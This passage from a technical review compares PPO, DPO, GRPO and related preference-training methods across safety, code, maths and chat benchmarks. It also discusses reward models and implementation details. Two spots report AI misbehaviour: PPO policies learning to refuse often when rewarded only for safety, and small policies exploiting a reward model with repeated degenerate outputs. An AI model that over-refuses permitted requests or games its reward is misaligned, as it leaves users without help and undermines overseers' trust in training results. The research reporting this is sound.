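| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO is clearly ahead in every row except the last, where DPO leads on both measures. Every preference pair remaining in that row's training data contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one, so the reward model learns only about safety. Refusing to answer is always safe, and PPO learned to refuse often, which made it less helpful. DPO's helpfulness also fell, but by less.

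In the paper's main results, the DPO figures match those for the twice-filtered pairs, while the PPO figures match those for all pairs. The twice-filtered pairs give DPO its best safety rate but its worst helpfulness on this list. DPO's safety rate also depended on the starting model. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning that model further on safe responses from the dataset raised this to the 71.8% in the table. PPO's safety rate was above 99% with either starting model.

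### Tasks where a program checks the answer

In their programming experiments, Xu and colleagues based PPO's reward on test results rather than a learned reward model. For DPO on the APPS problems, they sampled five programs per problem and labelled them using the same tests. When all five failed, they took a correct solution from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts.

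| Code Llama size | SFT | DPO on sampled programs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

DPO made every model worse, and PPO helped only the two larger ones. PPO again did best and DPO worst on the harder problems in CodeContest. The team trained DPO on correct and incorrect programs from that dataset, and after one epoch the 34B model produced a lot of meaningless code and solved no problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The score of zero suggests that the DPO run failed, and the team tuned only DPO's batch size. They also trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the best checkpoint, but stopped DPO after one epoch because it was already making the model worse.

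Li's results for mathematics are similar at one model size. The Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems, whose final answers a program can check, so the online methods probably learned from those checks. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, SFT on correct solutions 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. The standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.6 points for each method, so chance can't explain GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO.

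However, reinforcement learning produced the worst model in this comparison as well as the best. The other two versions of GRPO that Li tested solved 39.6% and 5.2% of the problems after a single epoch, the second far below the untrained model's 31.2%. At 0.5 billion parameters, even the best version was slightly behind DPO, at 32.5% against 34.0%.

These experiments support online training when the reward is exact, but they provide little evidence about whether a learned reward model is worth training. The programming rewards had no learned errors for PPO to exploit, and the mathematics rewards probably had none either.

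### The effect of the data

Ivison and colleagues made the broadest comparison with learned rewards. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. For DPO, they trained on the pairs directly. For PPO, they used the same pairs to train the reward model and took the prompts from them. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, on which the SFT model scored 56.8.

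| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead is 0.7 points. Run-to-run variation could be nearly as large, since another table in the paper gives 61.7 for a set-up described as the same as that of the PPO run that scored 62.2. But PPO led on all five datasets, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the methods were equal. PPO seems more likely to have a small real advantage than none.

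PPO's advantage over DPO varied by skill. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets combined, DPO was slightly safer.

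The choice of data had a much larger effect. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a difference of 9.5 points. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which badly damaged safety, the difference is still 4.8 points. Dataset size, which ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, explains some of this but was clearly not decisive. UltraFeedback gave the best result with 61,000 pairs, while the two largest datasets gave 56.9 and 57.8.

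A better reward model helped the policy less than the researchers had expected. They compared reward models of two sizes, each trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of six datasets, and then ran PPO with UltraFeedback prompts.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 sampling | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
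| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback data, replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the policy's average by 0.6 points, mostly through a five-point gain in mathematics. Adding data improved the 13B model by 19 points on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but the policy's average fell by 0.6 points. β was easier to set with the 70B model, which worked well at 0.0325, whereas lowering β from 0.05 hurt the policy with the 13B model. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise the rewards, and report that PPO worked well with reward models whose scores had very different ranges.

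A reward model also lets a team train on prompts that have no preference labels, which offline DPO cannot do. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, the best policy solved 62% of the GSM8K test problems, up from 46% for the SFT model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not improve overall performance.

Karouzos and colleagues found an even stronger effect of data when they tested models outside the domain of their preference labels. In one test, they trained policies on human preferences about Reddit summaries, then had them summarise news. GPT-5-nano compared the results with human-written summaries. With Llama 3.1 8B trained only on Reddit data, GRPO won 59% of these comparisons and DPO won 38%. When SFT also included news summaries, DPO won 69% and GRPO 61%. With OLMo 3 7B and the same addition to SFT, DPO won 67% and GRPO 56%.

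The largest gains came from pseudo-labels. A larger model wrote a summary of each news article, and the researchers used this as the chosen response and the dataset's original summary as the rejected one. For the Llama model, win rates were then 79% for DPO, 80% for GRPO, and 83% for both KTO and SFT. The gap between DPO and GRPO shrank from 21 points to less than two, and SFT, with no preference training, performed best. However, models trained on pseudo-labels tended to give nearly the same answer each time.

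One PPO result in this study looks more like a failed run than a fair test. On the safety task, the OLMo model's safety score in the new domain rose only from 48.2% before any training to 49.5% after SFT on both domains and then PPO.

### The same number of runs for every algorithm

For every algorithm, Spangher and colleagues tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight on the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm, making 27 combinations. The whole project took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 TPU-hours. The table shows, for a selection of the algorithms, how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the trained policy's response to the SFT model's.

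| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

IPO was a top performer only on the summarisation task. On the other task, it was barely better than the SFT model, although the paper's summary lists it among the consistent top performers.

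This comparison does not test whether DPO can do without a reward model. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, and the only source they describe for labelling new responses is a reward model. GRPO and REINFORCE learned from the same reward model and did about as well as DPO. PPO also used it but did worse, so its worse results must come from the algorithm or its settings.

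PPO's settings are a plausible cause. The third setting searched for PPO was the sampling temperature, at 1, 1.5 and 2. The search therefore left out the clip range, the critic's settings and λ, although Ahmadian and colleagues had seen reward rise steadily as they raised λ. DPO has far fewer settings, so the same number of runs, 27, covered a much larger share of the ones that matter. Neither search clearly found the optimum, because the best learning rate was the lowest in the grid for DPO on every task and for PPO on two of the three.

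The size of the lead is also uncertain. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so chance can easily move the difference between two algorithms by nine points. DPO's leads of 11 and 10 points over PPO are only just larger than that, and choosing the best of 27 runs increases the role of luck. The judge was about 70% accurate, so if its mistakes were random, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's 75% win rate suggests that some mistakes consistently favoured certain kinds of response.

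The policy and the reward model each had only 2 billion parameters, which also made them easy to break. Some policies earned high rewards while repeating the same output, and one answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa".

### Model size and 20 versions of DPO

Li instead gave all methods the same settings. About 240 runs used one codebase, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format.

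| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, best version | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO goes from last among the offline methods to first, and SFT falls from first to last between 3B and 7B. The comparison included no online methods at 3B or 7B, so the reversal applies only to SFT and single-stage methods and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning keeps its lead in larger models.

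Much of the reversal comes from formatting. The 3B model scores below the 1.5B one because it often ignored the answer format. Before training, it got 62.9% of problems right under a more lenient reading of its answers, but only 10.7% under the strict one. At 7B, SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points under the strict reading to about 0.6 under the lenient one, because SimPO scores 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher.

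SimPO's settings explain some of its poor results in small models. Li's set-up lists a γ of 0.5 for SimPO but no separate β. The shared β is 0.1, far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. With these values, the chosen response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected one's by 5, compared with 0.12 to 0.8 in the four settings that Meng and colleagues chose. A gap of 5 would make the average token about 150 times as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one. Almost no pair can reach that, so training keeps adjusting the model on pairs that it already ranks correctly. It is unclear why SimPO did so well at 7B with the same values.

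Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds for each. The original DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. None of the variants was significantly better, and SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Because making 19 comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05.

A test this strict can miss real improvements. The original DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so with five seeds a variant would have needed to lead by about six points to pass. ORPO led by 4.1 points, which would have been significant without the correction. ORPO includes an SFT term, and SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points at this size, so the gain may well be real. All versions used settings that suited the original DPO. The experiment is good evidence that replacing the loss and changing nothing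 else rarely helps much. It doesn't show how the versions would rank if each were tuned separately.

The choice of method hardly mattered outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and 0.47 points on general reasoning benchmarks.

### Unequal tuning

Rafailov and colleagues had designed DPO, Xu and colleagues had improved the recipe for PPO, and each group found that its own approach performed better. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Meng and colleagues suspected the same pattern in earlier comparisons of DPO's variants.

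A badly tuned DPO baseline could account for large differences in final quality. Xu and colleagues used the same DPO learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for models from 7 to 34 billion parameters and for four datasets. In Mahadik and colleagues' sweeps, DPO settings often transferred badly between models and datasets. The failures on programming problems could therefore come from DPO itself, its data or an untuned learning rate.

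Using the same settings for every method, as in Li's study, removes the researchers' influence but favours whichever method suits the chosen values. Giving each method the same number of runs, as in Spangher and colleagues' study, favours methods with fewer settings to tune. This second kind of comparison fairly reflects how hard PPO is to use for a team with a limited budget, but it is a poor guide to what PPO can achieve after a full search.

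Reinforcement learning leads by the most on programming and school mathematics, where answers can be checked. With learned rewards, the evidence is less consistent. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led on dialogue at every β they tried for either method, but the lead is clear only when a reward model scores the responses. Ivison and colleagues found a lead on every dataset, but it is about as small as the difference between two reports of the same run. Spangher and colleagues are the only team known to have searched the learning rate for both methods, and they found PPO behind a version of DPO that relied on a reward model. A fair test would tune offline DPO and a reinforcement-learning method separately on the same learned-reward task and run several seeds at each method's best settings, but none of these comparisons does all of that.

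The difference in compute makes the small leads harder to interpret. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, after about ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. If both used the same amount of hardware, training one PPO policy and its reward model took as much compute as about nine DPO runs. That is enough to try three learning rates with three values of β, and tuning DPO this way might eliminate PPO's lead of 0.7 points.

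## Experiments that isolate the reward model's contribution

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, in where the responses come from and in what labels them. Better results from PPO therefore don't show that the reward model is the cause. Online DPO is an intermediate case that keeps DPO's loss but trains on responses sampled from the model being trained.

| Method | Loss | Responses | Labels |
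|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO | Collected before training | Collected before training |
| Online DPO | DPO | From the current policy | Added during training, often by a reward model |
| PPO and GRPO | Policy gradient | From the current policy | Added during training, by a reward model or an answer check |

Comparing online DPO with GRPO tests the effect of the loss, and comparing it with offline DPO tests the effect of fresh responses. Fresh responses need labels, which the DPO-trained policy could supply itself, since its implicit reward can score any response.

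### The policy as a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model, a separate network with its own scoring layer. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same preference pairs, using three datasets (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena), and measured how often each ranked new pairs correctly. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three training datasets.

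| Starting model | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

The two types of reward model were about equal on their own dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%, by about three points on average. It also did better than the other type when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

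Gemma 2B was an exception when trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and scored 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model scored 5.7 and 6.9 points higher on RewardBench.

The implicit reward was also slightly harder to tune. Lin and colleagues searched learning rates and numbers of epochs for both the explicit reward model and the implicit reward, and also β for DPO. For Gemma 7B, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across the reported settings for the explicit model, and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit reward. They tuned both on UltraFeedback and reused the settings elsewhere. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings often transfer badly between datasets, so this reuse may explain some of the implicit reward's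 deficit.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the difference in accuracy affects the policy. They started from a Gemma 2B policy that had already completed offline DPO and won 10.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. In each of two further rounds, the policy generated new responses, one of the two reward models labelled them, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. The win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one. Only the source of the labels differed, so this is direct evidence that a separate reward model helps. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and they report no error bars for the win rates.

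### New wording and new subjects

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause of the accuracy gap. Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but they compute the reward differently. An explicit model applies a scoring layer to the hidden representation of the finished response, the list of numbers the network computes to encode the text. An implicit model's reward depends on the probabilities of the individual tokens.

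Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, all equally likely at first, and the only training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, DPO raises the "Yes" logit, lowers the "No" logit by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the result after the "Yes" and "No" logits have each moved by 2.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
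|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.25 | 0.776 | +1.13 |
| No (rejected) | 0.25 | 0.014 | −2.87 |
| Certainly | 0.25 | 0.105 | −0.87 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.105 | −0.87 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but it has lost as much probability as "Never", so the implicit reward scores "Certainly" and "Never" the same. An explicit reward model can score "Certainly" higher, provided that the pretrained network represents it similarly to "Yes", because raising the score of "Yes" then also raises the score of "Certainly".

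Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. With longer responses it can do worse than chance, because making one token more likely can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. In one experiment, they wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%.

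The researchers also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data, without fixing the representations. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
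| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Another set of mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models performed better than implicit ones on new wording, but not on new subjects. After training on chat, they were ten points less accurate than implicit ones on mathematics and code, a reversal the paper does not explain. Lin and colleagues tested mostly on other collections of chat and summaries, which may be why they found such a consistent advantage for the explicit model.

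The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the gap was 10.6 points in this study but averaged 1.7 points in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used different models. The two papers share an author, Yong Lin, so they are not fully independent.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is less accurate because its model has to learn to generate good responses as well as rank them. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes through a graph, where the better route visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the model trained with the implicit reward never generated a valid route. The difficulty of generation therefore doesn't explain the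 accuracy gap. It could still explain why DPO policies generate worse responses, as Swamy and colleagues proposed.

### Fresh responses with the same loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies with the IPO loss, both offline and online, on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the offline pairs and judged the final policies in place of people. A smaller preference model, trained on those pairs, labelled the policy's fresh responses during the online runs, so the online policies learned from no additional gold labels.

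The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain why the online policies did better, because the researchers varied the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs but used one setting for the online runs.

They then tested five possible explanations.

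| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more responses | Train offline on all the data from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on the chat dataset |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policies | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking pairs | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked better but wrote worse responses |
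| The loss on pairs is at fault | Fine-tune only on the better response in each pair | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly on two of three datasets |

The random-order test is the most informative about the reward model. The shuffled data contained the same responses and labels as the online run, and replaying the data in its original order reproduced that run. The preference model's labels were therefore not enough by themselves. They helped most when they applied to responses the policy was likely to write at that point in training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses could be slightly out of date.

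With the larger policies, training on shuffled data came closer to online performance on two of three datasets. It also matched online training when the loss used only the better responses. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in today's larger models than it did in these experiments.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) suggests that fresh responses help because sampling from the current policy is mode-seeking, as is pushing down the probability of rejected responses. Mode-seeking training moves probability towards a few good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Offline DPO pushes down rejected responses but doesn't sample fresh ones, so on this account it gets only part of the benefit. According to Tang and colleagues, the same paper found no clear gain from online training when the offline data already covered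 the highest-reward responses.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare all three factors most directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated responses. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the responses. The same public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, labelled the chat responses in every version, and an answer check labelled the mathematics responses.

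The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, for the policies trained on mathematics, and scores on two chat benchmarks for those trained on chat.

| Method | Steps between updates | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No updates | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
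| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's gain on each benchmark, although both used the same source of labels. A reward model therefore adds much more when it scores responses from a recent policy. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps was enough. On Arena-Hard, the policy with updates every ten steps scored seven points below the fully online one, so the acceptable delay between updates may depend on the task.

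The choice of loss mattered less. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, higher on Arena-Hard and about the same on mathematics. Spangher and colleagues also found that online DPO performed about as well as the simpler reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO's lead over DPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment shrank once DPO trained online. Much of PPO's advantage in earlier comparisons probably came from fresh, labelled responses, which DPO can also use.

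Online DPO had its own tuning problems. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits step size when gradients are close to zero, reduced the problem but slowed training unless they also adjusted the learning rate or gradient clipping. On chat, updating every 100 steps was too unstable. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed could make responses collapse to a very short length. Responses tended to get longer with the reward model, so the team selected checkpoints by a length-corrected reward.

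Training on fresh responses may make some remedies for offline DPO unnecessary. Adding an SFT term to the loss did not help on mathematics, where the probability of the chosen responses didn't fall much.

### One round of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO updates the responses in a few large rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way. To show why a fixed dataset is not enough, it cites an Anthropic run in which the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the original model's averaged more than e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A dataset collected before such a run would contain few of the responses that the policy writes by the end.

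The recipe has three rounds, each starting with 20,000 prompts. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The paper gives the number of responses as eight in one place and 16 in another. A reward model, trained by the team for one epoch on a mix of public preference datasets, scores every response. The highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, unless the two are identical. DPO then trains the policy for two epochs on all the pairs collected so far, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1. Each round continues training the policy from the previous one, while the original SFT model remains the reference.

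On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model won 10.2% of comparisons, the offline DPO model 22.5% and the iterative DPO model 31.3%. Fresh sampling may not explain the whole difference between the two DPO models, because the iterative model also benefited from a reward model trained on a wide range of preference data. The iterative model's score also depended on the evaluation setup, rising to 37.2% under another configuration of the same benchmark. The team could raise the original 31.3% to 44.8%, but results on academic tests then dropped significantly. Over-optimisation is therefore still a risk when DPO replaces PPO.

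Iterative DPO with a reward model brings back five of the nine settings that DPO removed: the reward model's size, initialisation and learning rate, the sampling temperature and the limit on response length. The reward model also needs its own data and number of epochs. Iterative DPO adds new settings too, such as the number of responses per prompt, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing pairs.

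The list excludes the clip range, the critic and advantage estimation. It also excludes reward normalisation, because the pairs depend only on the order of the scores. If eight responses score between −0.4 and 2.1, doubling every score leaves the selected pair unchanged. Retraining the reward model may change the pairs, but unlike in PPO, a change in the spread of the scores does not alter the effective strength of β.

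The drawback is that training ignores the size of the gap between scores and every response in the middle. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information. Its method takes a small set of candidate responses, multiplies the policy's current probability for each by e^{ηr/τ}, where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. It then trains the policy to match these targets. With η/τ at 1, candidates that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get targets of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. This is the formula for the optimal policy from DPO's derivation, applied to a few candidates and to the current policy instead of the reference model. The ratio τ/η takes the place of β, so the spread of the reward model's scores affects training again.

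The evidence for DDO-RM is thin. The experiment used one model with 410 million parameters, one dataset and three seeds. The only candidate responses were the two already in each preference pair, so it did not test newly sampled responses or larger candidate sets. The policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly after DDO-RM and 52.4% after DPO, compared with 50% for random guessing. Tang and colleagues found that this ranking accuracy is a poor indicator of the quality of a policy's own responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fair comparison is with PPO using the same reward model, and they have not yet run that comparison.

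### Other sources of labels

A reward model is only one way to label fresh responses. The table compares the tuning that each source of labels requires beyond online DPO's own settings.

| Source of labels | Settings it adds | Cost of trying another policy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Size, starting model, data, learning rate, epochs | Low, because the same reward model scores the new responses |
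| Language-model judge | Choice of judge, prompt, choices or scores | One or more judge calls per pair |
| Policy's implicit reward | None | Low, but the labels change with the policy |
| People | Instructions, number of labellers per pair | New labels for new responses |
| Answer check | Matching rules, choice of problems | Very low |

*Language-model judges.* *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback (OAIF), proposed by Guo and others in 2024. At each training step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt and another language model picks the better one. These labels work with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The judge needs no training, but its prompt is another setting to choose, and rewording it can change the winner, as in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao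 and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge agreed with people more often when it scored responses than when it chose between two. The method it introduces, which trains on such scores, outperformed OAIF and an online RLHF baseline in the paper's tests.

A strong judge can be too expensive to use throughout training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. The researchers treat training directly on the expert's scores as the best achievable result, but consider it impractical. Haiku 4.5 therefore also serves as a cheaper proxy reward model, which receives the expert's written feedback. This design avoids training a reward model from human comparisons, but the policy could still exploit the proxy's errors.

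The policy itself can label responses through its implicit reward. This adds no settings, and multiplying the reward by a different β doesn't change which response ranks highest. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward's labels were much less useful than the explicit model's. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies ranked their own fresh responses no better than chance, even after online training. A badly tuned first round can also produce bad labels for the next, so errors carry over much as they do from a reward model to PPO. A policy can instead judge its own responses in words. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) lists three methods that rely on the policy's own feedback: RLC, which uses the policy's self-evaluation as the reward for reinforcement learning; self-rewarding language models, which grade responses for iterative DPO; and Self-JUDGE, which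 first trains the policy to judge.

Human labels avoid a learned proxy, but every new training run produces new responses that need labels. With three rounds of 20,000 pairs each, trying nine combinations of learning rate and β would take 540,000 labels. Dong and colleagues used a reward model because human feedback was too expensive for open-source teams. Once trained, a reward model can label the responses from all nine runs without further human work, so it is valuable for tuning even if its labels are less accurate than people's.

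A program that compares answers with a known solution needs no training, but a team still has to choose suitable problems and rules for matching answers. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs and multiple-choice questions, and used a checker that accepts different forms of the same number, such as 1/2 and 0.5. About half of the mathematics prompts in each batch produced no preference pair, because the responses were all right or all wrong.

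Their experiments also show where such a check can replace a reward model. All the runs in the table used online DPO and started from the same Llama model.

| Source of labels | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Answer check, mathematics prompts | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Reward model, chat prompts | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both | 57.3 | 57.1 |

The answer check was enough for mathematics, but it produced less than a third of the reward model's gain on Arena-Hard, which includes some mathematics and coding prompts. Training only on chat with the reward model cut the mathematics score by 12 points. Using both sources almost matched the answer check on mathematics and gave the best chat score of the four. A learned reward model or another judge is therefore still useful for open-ended chat, where no program can check whether a response is good.

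## Reports from training teams and the recipes of released models

Most of the experiments described so far began with working code and settings that someone had already narrowed down. Training teams' reports also cover the earlier work, including bugs, diverging runs and abandoned methods. Reports on released models show which method the developers chose and sometimes why.

### A reward with the wrong sign

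Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. They had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, which people spot easily. The policy maximises the reward model's score, r, minus the KL penalty, so reversing the sign of the whole expression rewards moving away from the reference model. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too. The table shows the most natural reading of how the two changes combined.

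| Code | What the policy maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | r − β KL | Fluent text with high scores |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + β KL | Gibberish |
| Whole reward and penalty both reversed | −r − β KL | Fluent text with the lowest possible scores |

DPO would not prevent this kind of error. If a team accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected responses, the optimal policy is the one in the last row. The loss falls as usual, so the team has to read the responses to notice the swap. The two-stage pipeline does have more places for such a mistake, because the reward passes through scoring, normalisation, the KL penalty and advantage estimation before it reaches the policy.

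Ziegler and colleagues' pipeline was especially hard to debug because, for some tasks, it collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy in the same run. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and the team often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find it. Bad labels could also reach the reward model before quality checks caught them. The team planned to work in batches in future, repeating a cycle of collecting labels, training the reward model, and training the policy with the reward model frozen.

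### Details that no sweep covers

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They list 25 implementation details, 16 of which concern the reward model or PPO. Many are choices in the code that a hyperparameter sweep would not include.

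A common shortcut is to use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length. The training loss ignores padding, so it also ignores the end marker. As a result, the model doesn't learn to stop and often keeps writing. This mistake happens during SFT, so it can affect DPO as well as PPO.

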